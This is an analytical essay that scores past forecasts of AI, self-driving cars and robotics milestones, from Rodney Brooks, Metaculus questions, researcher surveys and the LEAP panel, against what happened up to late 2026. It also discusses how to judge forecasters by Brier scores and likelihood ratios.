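On 1 January 2018 Rodney Brooks published dated predictions about self-driving cars, robots and AI, and space travel. He promised to score them every year until 2050, when he will be 95. Most say that something will happen "no earlier than" a given year. Some add a year by which it will have happened, and a few say "not in my lifetime", meaning not before 2050. Brooks, in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, settled the last of those dated before 2030 in the summer of 2026, calling seven of them early. These are some of the results:

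| Prediction | Brooks's date | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Driverless taxis in ten major US cities | Not before 2025 | Early 2026 |
| The same in 50 of the 100 biggest | Not before 2028 | 15 cities by October 2026 |
| Driverless taxis that go wherever the passenger wants, in part of one major city | Not before 2032 | Arguably 2024 |
| A city closes a sizeable area to human drivers | 2027 to 2031 | No city has plans to |
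| A widely accepted "next big thing" in AI after deep learning | 2023 to 2027 | Large language models, 2023 |
| Robot that gives elderly people several kinds of physical help | Not before 2028 | No solid demonstration of even one kind |

Brooks thinks his predictions have held up well and were slightly too optimistic overall, although many readers in 2018 found them very pessimistic. But a "no earlier than" prediction is wrong only if the event happens before the given date, so someone who had said "not before 2040" about everything would also have a good record on robots so far. Without probabilities, nobody can calculate a Brier score for Brooks.

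Brooks's predictions were most useful where other people were promising something sooner. In January 2026 he looked back at twenty predictions about self-driving cars that executives had made by 2017. Eighteen had passed their dates, and none of those had come true. In April 2019 Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, said there would be more than a million Tesla robotaxis on the road in 2020. Brooks replied that there would be none at the end of 2020, and he was right.

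His clearest miss is the third row of the table. He admits that Waymo's San Francisco service looks and feels like what he had expected to see eight years later. He doesn't count it as a plain error, because remote staff advise the cars and gig workers close doors that passengers leave open. In January 2025 he added a category for such cases, called "hemming and hawing". He didn't mention remote help in his 2018 wording, so an independent judge might well have marked him as several years too pessimistic. But the wording did require arbitrary destinations, and Waymo rarely drops him right at his house.

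He dropped the objection to remote help when he scored the 50-city prediction, which made it easier to prove him wrong. He scored it early because Waymo would have had to grow from 10 cities to 50 in 2027. Waymo was already in 15 cities by October 2026, but it would still have to more than triple that number in a year.

More recently, in January 2026, Brooks wrote that Tesla was years away from realistically deploying a taxi with no steering wheel, and that he wouldn't be surprised if it never did. But eleven months later, Tesla's Cybercab, which has no steering wheel, was carrying the public in Austin and Dallas.

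### Metaculus's AI milestones

At about the start of 2017, Metaculus launched a series of 16 questions on AI milestones. According to Metaculus' *When will AI arrive?*, they covered driverless trucks and taxis, assembly robots, poker, speech transcription, programming and an exam in which a machine would compete against three capable people. Two of them show how differently physical and mental milestones could turn out:

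| | AI writes simple programs | Driverless truck crosses the United States |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasters | 170 | 232 |
| Median forecast | November 2026 | June 2020 |
| Middle half of the forecast | March 2023 to July 2032 | April 2019 to November 2021 |
| Recorded result | July 2021 | January 2025 |

The median forecast for Metaculus' *When will programs write programs for us?* (2016) was more than five years too late. The question resolved to the day OpenAI published its paper on Codex, a model that writes code. The forecast for Metaculus' *When will the first driverless cargo truck make a cross-USA trip?* (2017) was at least four and a half years too early. That question resolved to its final deadline, which presumably means that no truck had made the trip by then.

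Both results fell outside the middle half of their forecasts, but the truck forecast was much worse. On Metaculus's baseline score, where spreading probability evenly over all the possible dates earns zero, the forecasters scored 9.3 on programs and −49 on trucks. They had been unsure when AI would write programs, so being wrong about the date lowered their score only a little. They had been more confident about trucks, putting half of their probability into a period of less than three years.

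Events in two other questions about physical technology also look likely to happen later than forecast. The median for Metaculus' *When will there be machine-kindergartner parity in LEGO construction?* was September 2026 in December 2024, but had slipped to March 2027 by October 2025, according to a list of related questions on Metaculus (2024). Anthony (2017) asked when half of new cars sold in the US would be fully autonomous. The median was December 2031, but nobody sells such a car yet.

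### Etzioni's canaries

In a 2020 article, Oren Etzioni looked for developments that would warn of human-level AI. His candidates included AI that formulates its own learning problems, fully self-driving cars and AI doctors. Cremer and Whittlestone took the word "canaries" from this article.

He gave no dates or tests for his canaries, so nobody can score them properly, and someone in 2026 could claim that all three had been met or that none had. AI has partly met the first, since Anthropic estimates that Claude led about a quarter of the company's research in August 2026, though people still supervised it. Driverless taxis have met the second within set areas but not everywhere. The third has not been fully met, because chatbots answer medical questions, but a doctor also examines patients and takes responsibility for treating them.

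### What researchers expected in 2016 and 2019

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports a 2016 survey of 352 machine-learning researchers about 32 milestones. Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022) asked 296 researchers about many of the same milestones, mostly in the autumn of 2019. The table gives the year by which the typical respondent thought each milestone had a 50% chance of happening.

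| Milestone | 2016 survey | 2019 survey | State in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drive a truck better than a person | 2027 | – | Open |
| Drive better than the median person in a wide range of conditions | – | 2029 | Open |
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop employee | 2022 | 2029 | Robots are still slower |
| Assemble any LEGO set | 2024 | 2028 | Apparently not |
| Assemble an IKEA chair faster than a person | – | 2025 | Early research |
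| Translate as well as an untrained bilingual person | 2024 | 2024 | Done, roughly on time |
| Write simple Python programs | 2024 | 2029 | Done, years early |
| Write a good history essay (for high school in 2016, college in 2019) | 2026 | 2029 | Done, years early |
| Match the best Putnam contestants | 2050 | 2032 | Done |
| Routinely prove theorems fit for top journals | 2059 | 2039 | Largely done |

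The last row is only "largely" done because the AI must also choose which theorems to prove.

In 2019, the researchers' median forecast was that driving would be solved in ten years, which may yet prove accurate. Executives had promised driverless cars much sooner, and people remember those promises instead. The researchers' largest errors were in their forecasts about mathematics.

The two surveys defined reaching a milestone slightly differently. In 2016 it was enough that one of the best-resourced laboratories could reach it within a year if it chose to, while in 2019 somebody had to have reached it publicly, which should have made the forecast dates later. But by the averaging method that Zhang and colleagues preferred, the dates for 13 of the 18 milestones in both surveys were earlier in 2019. The date for an AI-written novel on the *New York Times* bestseller list moved from 2059 to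 2034.

The figures in the 2019 column are also rough, because each is based on answers from only 11 to 22 people. The answers depended on how the question was asked. Researchers asked to name a year gave a median of ten years for laundry, while others asked for probabilities gave it a 50% chance within five.

The 2016 answers implied that about four milestones would be reached by the start of 2022, and Zhang and colleagues counted two. The 2019 answers implied between one and two, and they counted one. Chance could account for both differences. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* later found that the 2016 respondents had predicted six milestones too early and six too late. The only result outside their 90% range was that AI had still not beaten people at the video game Angry Birds.

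That tally overstated their accuracy, because a forecast of 2050 can't look badly wrong until the event happens. Asterisk had to treat the Putnam and theorem milestones as still open, and they have since become the survey's biggest misses. A reader commenting on *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* was harsher about a 2022 survey. Its respondents predicted that several milestones were about five years away, but ChatGPT reached them within months. They also put at least one milestone about five years away that AI had already reached. The reader suspected that the 2016 respondents had just been lucky.

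Zhang and colleagues also found no correlation between when a researcher expected the milestones and when the same researcher expected human-level AI. Either most respondents didn't treat these milestones as signposts, or they answered each question without thinking about the others.

### The Riemann hypothesis and LEAP's revisions

In 2025 the median expert on the LEAP panel gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems by 2040. In November 2026 mathematicians had a proof of one of these problems, the Riemann hypothesis, that AI had helped to produce. The official answer will take longer because the Clay Mathematics Institute has a waiting period.

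The panel had already started to revise its views by then. In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute repeated one of its first questions, nine months after originally asking it. Panellists rated how important AI will be by 2040 on a scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver, with credit cards at level 7 ("technology of the decade"), electricity at 8 (the century) and agriculture at 9 (the millennium). Among people who answered both times, the average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 for experts, from 7.50 to 7.89 for superforecasters and from 7.18 to 7.25 for the public.

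These changes are modest overall, but the panellists disagreed a lot. About 15% moved up by more than one level and 11% moved down by more than one. Still, the share of experts who thought "technology of the century" the most likely outcome rose from 38% to 53%.

In the same survey, the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the experts' median year for it is 2050, and the superforecasters' is 2047. They gave these answers six months before the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, and while one new model was making most of the progress in task length that they expected for all of 2026. Private investment in AI had also passed their median forecast for 2030 in a single year. One upward revision is not enough to show that the panel reacts too slowly, but later surveys that keep moving in the same direction will suggest it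 does, because a good forecaster's revisions should be hard to predict.

### Do physical milestones really come late?

There are exceptions in both directions:

| | Earlier than forecast | Later than forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Physical | Waymo's San Francisco service, by Brooks's date | Cross-country truck; laundry; IKEA chair |
| Mental | All the Atari games; simple programs; the Putnam | Angry Birds; Montezuma's Revenge |

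The Atari milestone was to beat professional testers at every game on the old console. The 2016 respondents expected this in about 2025, and DeepMind's Agent57 met the usual version of the benchmark in 2020. Angry Birds looked easier to them, with a median forecast of 2019. Zhang and colleagues suggest that large companies may not have tried, since university groups have won the contest in most years. According to *Atari early*, the contest's website cited the survey as pressure to do better.

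Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, scored his own forecasts for 2017. He had given a 70% chance that by the end of that year AI would be better than people at Montezuma's Revenge, a game that requires long exploration, but it wasn't. He was also too optimistic about speech recognition and the strategy game StarCraft, though several of his other forecasts came true.

Some early questions about driverless cars also resolved in favour of fast progress. Wharton's *Good Judgment “Disruptions from Vehicle Innovations” Challenge* (2018) reports that three of the four in its 2016 tournament did. The fourth was whether Google would announce public testing of its fully autonomous cars before 2017, and the announcement came less than four months late. In the next tournament, forecasters predicted whether Waymo would launch a driverless service for the public before July 2018. Wharton counted that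 as a yes in March. But the rules in Good Judgment Open's *Before 1 July 2018, will Waymo launch a driverless transportation service* (2017) accepted a service for a selected group of early riders, with a safety operator in any seat except the driver's, and the answer would have been no under stricter rules.

Differences in how far ahead the forecasts looked explain some of the pattern. In 2016 researchers put laundry less than six years away and theorem-proving more than forty. Ten years later, there has been time for laundry to be late, but theorem-proving can't be late until 2059, so that forecast could only have been proved wrong by now if the milestone came early. It is fairer to compare milestones that researchers expected at about the same time. In 2016 they expected translation, simple programs, the Atari games and LEGO in between eight and nine years. The three mental milestones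 came early or roughly on time, and LEGO is late. The pattern holds in this comparison, but it includes only one physical milestone.

Famous failed forecasts are also a poor sample. Brooks (2022) explains in *Predictions Scorecard, 2022 January 01* that he chose his subjects because there was so much hype about them. Anyone who looks for failed forecasts among hyped technologies will find many, and most of these came from people selling cars. Mental milestones have the opposite problem, because people remember the ones that surprised them, such as ChatGPT, and forget others, such as Montezuma's Revenge.

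The best way to avoid cherry-picking forecasts is to score every question in a set chosen in advance. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) did this for 111 questions that Open Philanthropy had commissioned in 2019, 69 of which had clear answers by June 2023. Forecasters had underestimated progress on benchmarks, overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of publications, and slightly overestimated the economic indicators. Few of the questions were about robots or cars, so forecasts of those signposts may show a somewhat different pattern.

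Metaculus has also reviewed all 152 of its resolved questions about AI. It reports a Brier score of 0.207 on the 64 yes-or-no questions, which is only somewhat better than the 0.25 that forecasters would have scored by always answering 50%.

Forecasters can reasonably add a few years to the dates companies announce for robots and vehicles. They have less reason to add years to dates from researchers or forecasting sites. For mathematics and programming, they should widen their forecasts to include earlier dates.

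### What one outcome can teach

If the official answer is yes, the median LEAP expert's forecast of 60% will get a Brier score of 0.16, while a forecast of 90% would get a better score of 0.01. That wouldn't show that the person who said 90% is the better forecaster, because if the true chance was 60%, they were overconfident and got lucky.

Such a result is only weak evidence about which forecaster has the better model of the world. Suppose we trusted two experts equally, and one had given the event a 60% chance and the other 40%. If the event happens, the likelihood ratio is 0.6/0.4 = 1.5, so by Bayes' rule, our probability that the first expert had the better model should rise from 50% to 60%. We would need about 25 independent events like this to tell the two apart with any confidence.

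Christiano lost about a dozen bets on driverless taxis, but they all depended on nearly the same event, so they are closer to one failed forecast than to twelve. He had given that event a probability of 60%, and events with that probability fail to happen two times in five.

Forecasters were on the right side of two Metaculus questions from December 2015, though the pair can also be misread as a success on a mental task and a failure on a physical one. They gave AI a 90% chance of beating a professionally ranked human at the board game Go in 2016 (Adrian, 2015), and AlphaGo did so that March. They gave fully autonomous cars a 35% chance of arriving by 2018 (zavaindar, 2015), and the answer was no. The Go question stayed open until March 2016, weeks after DeepMind had announced AlphaGo's victory over the European champion.

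The date of an event can be much more informative than the fact that it happened. The 60% covered about 15 years, and the proof came after roughly 1.4. If the experts had thought the problem equally likely to fall in any year in which it was still open, the chance of an answer so soon would have been:

1 − 0.4^(1.4/15) = 8%

They probably expected the chance to grow as AI improved, which would make the figure lower still. Suppose another forecaster had also said 60% by 2040, but 30% by the end of November 2026. The likelihood ratio in her favour is 0.30/0.08, or nearly 4, so if we had trusted both views equally, we should now give hers a probability of almost 80%. Questions with several deadlines can distinguish between such forecasts, unlike a single yes-or-no question about 2040, and they also give forecasters an answer sooner.
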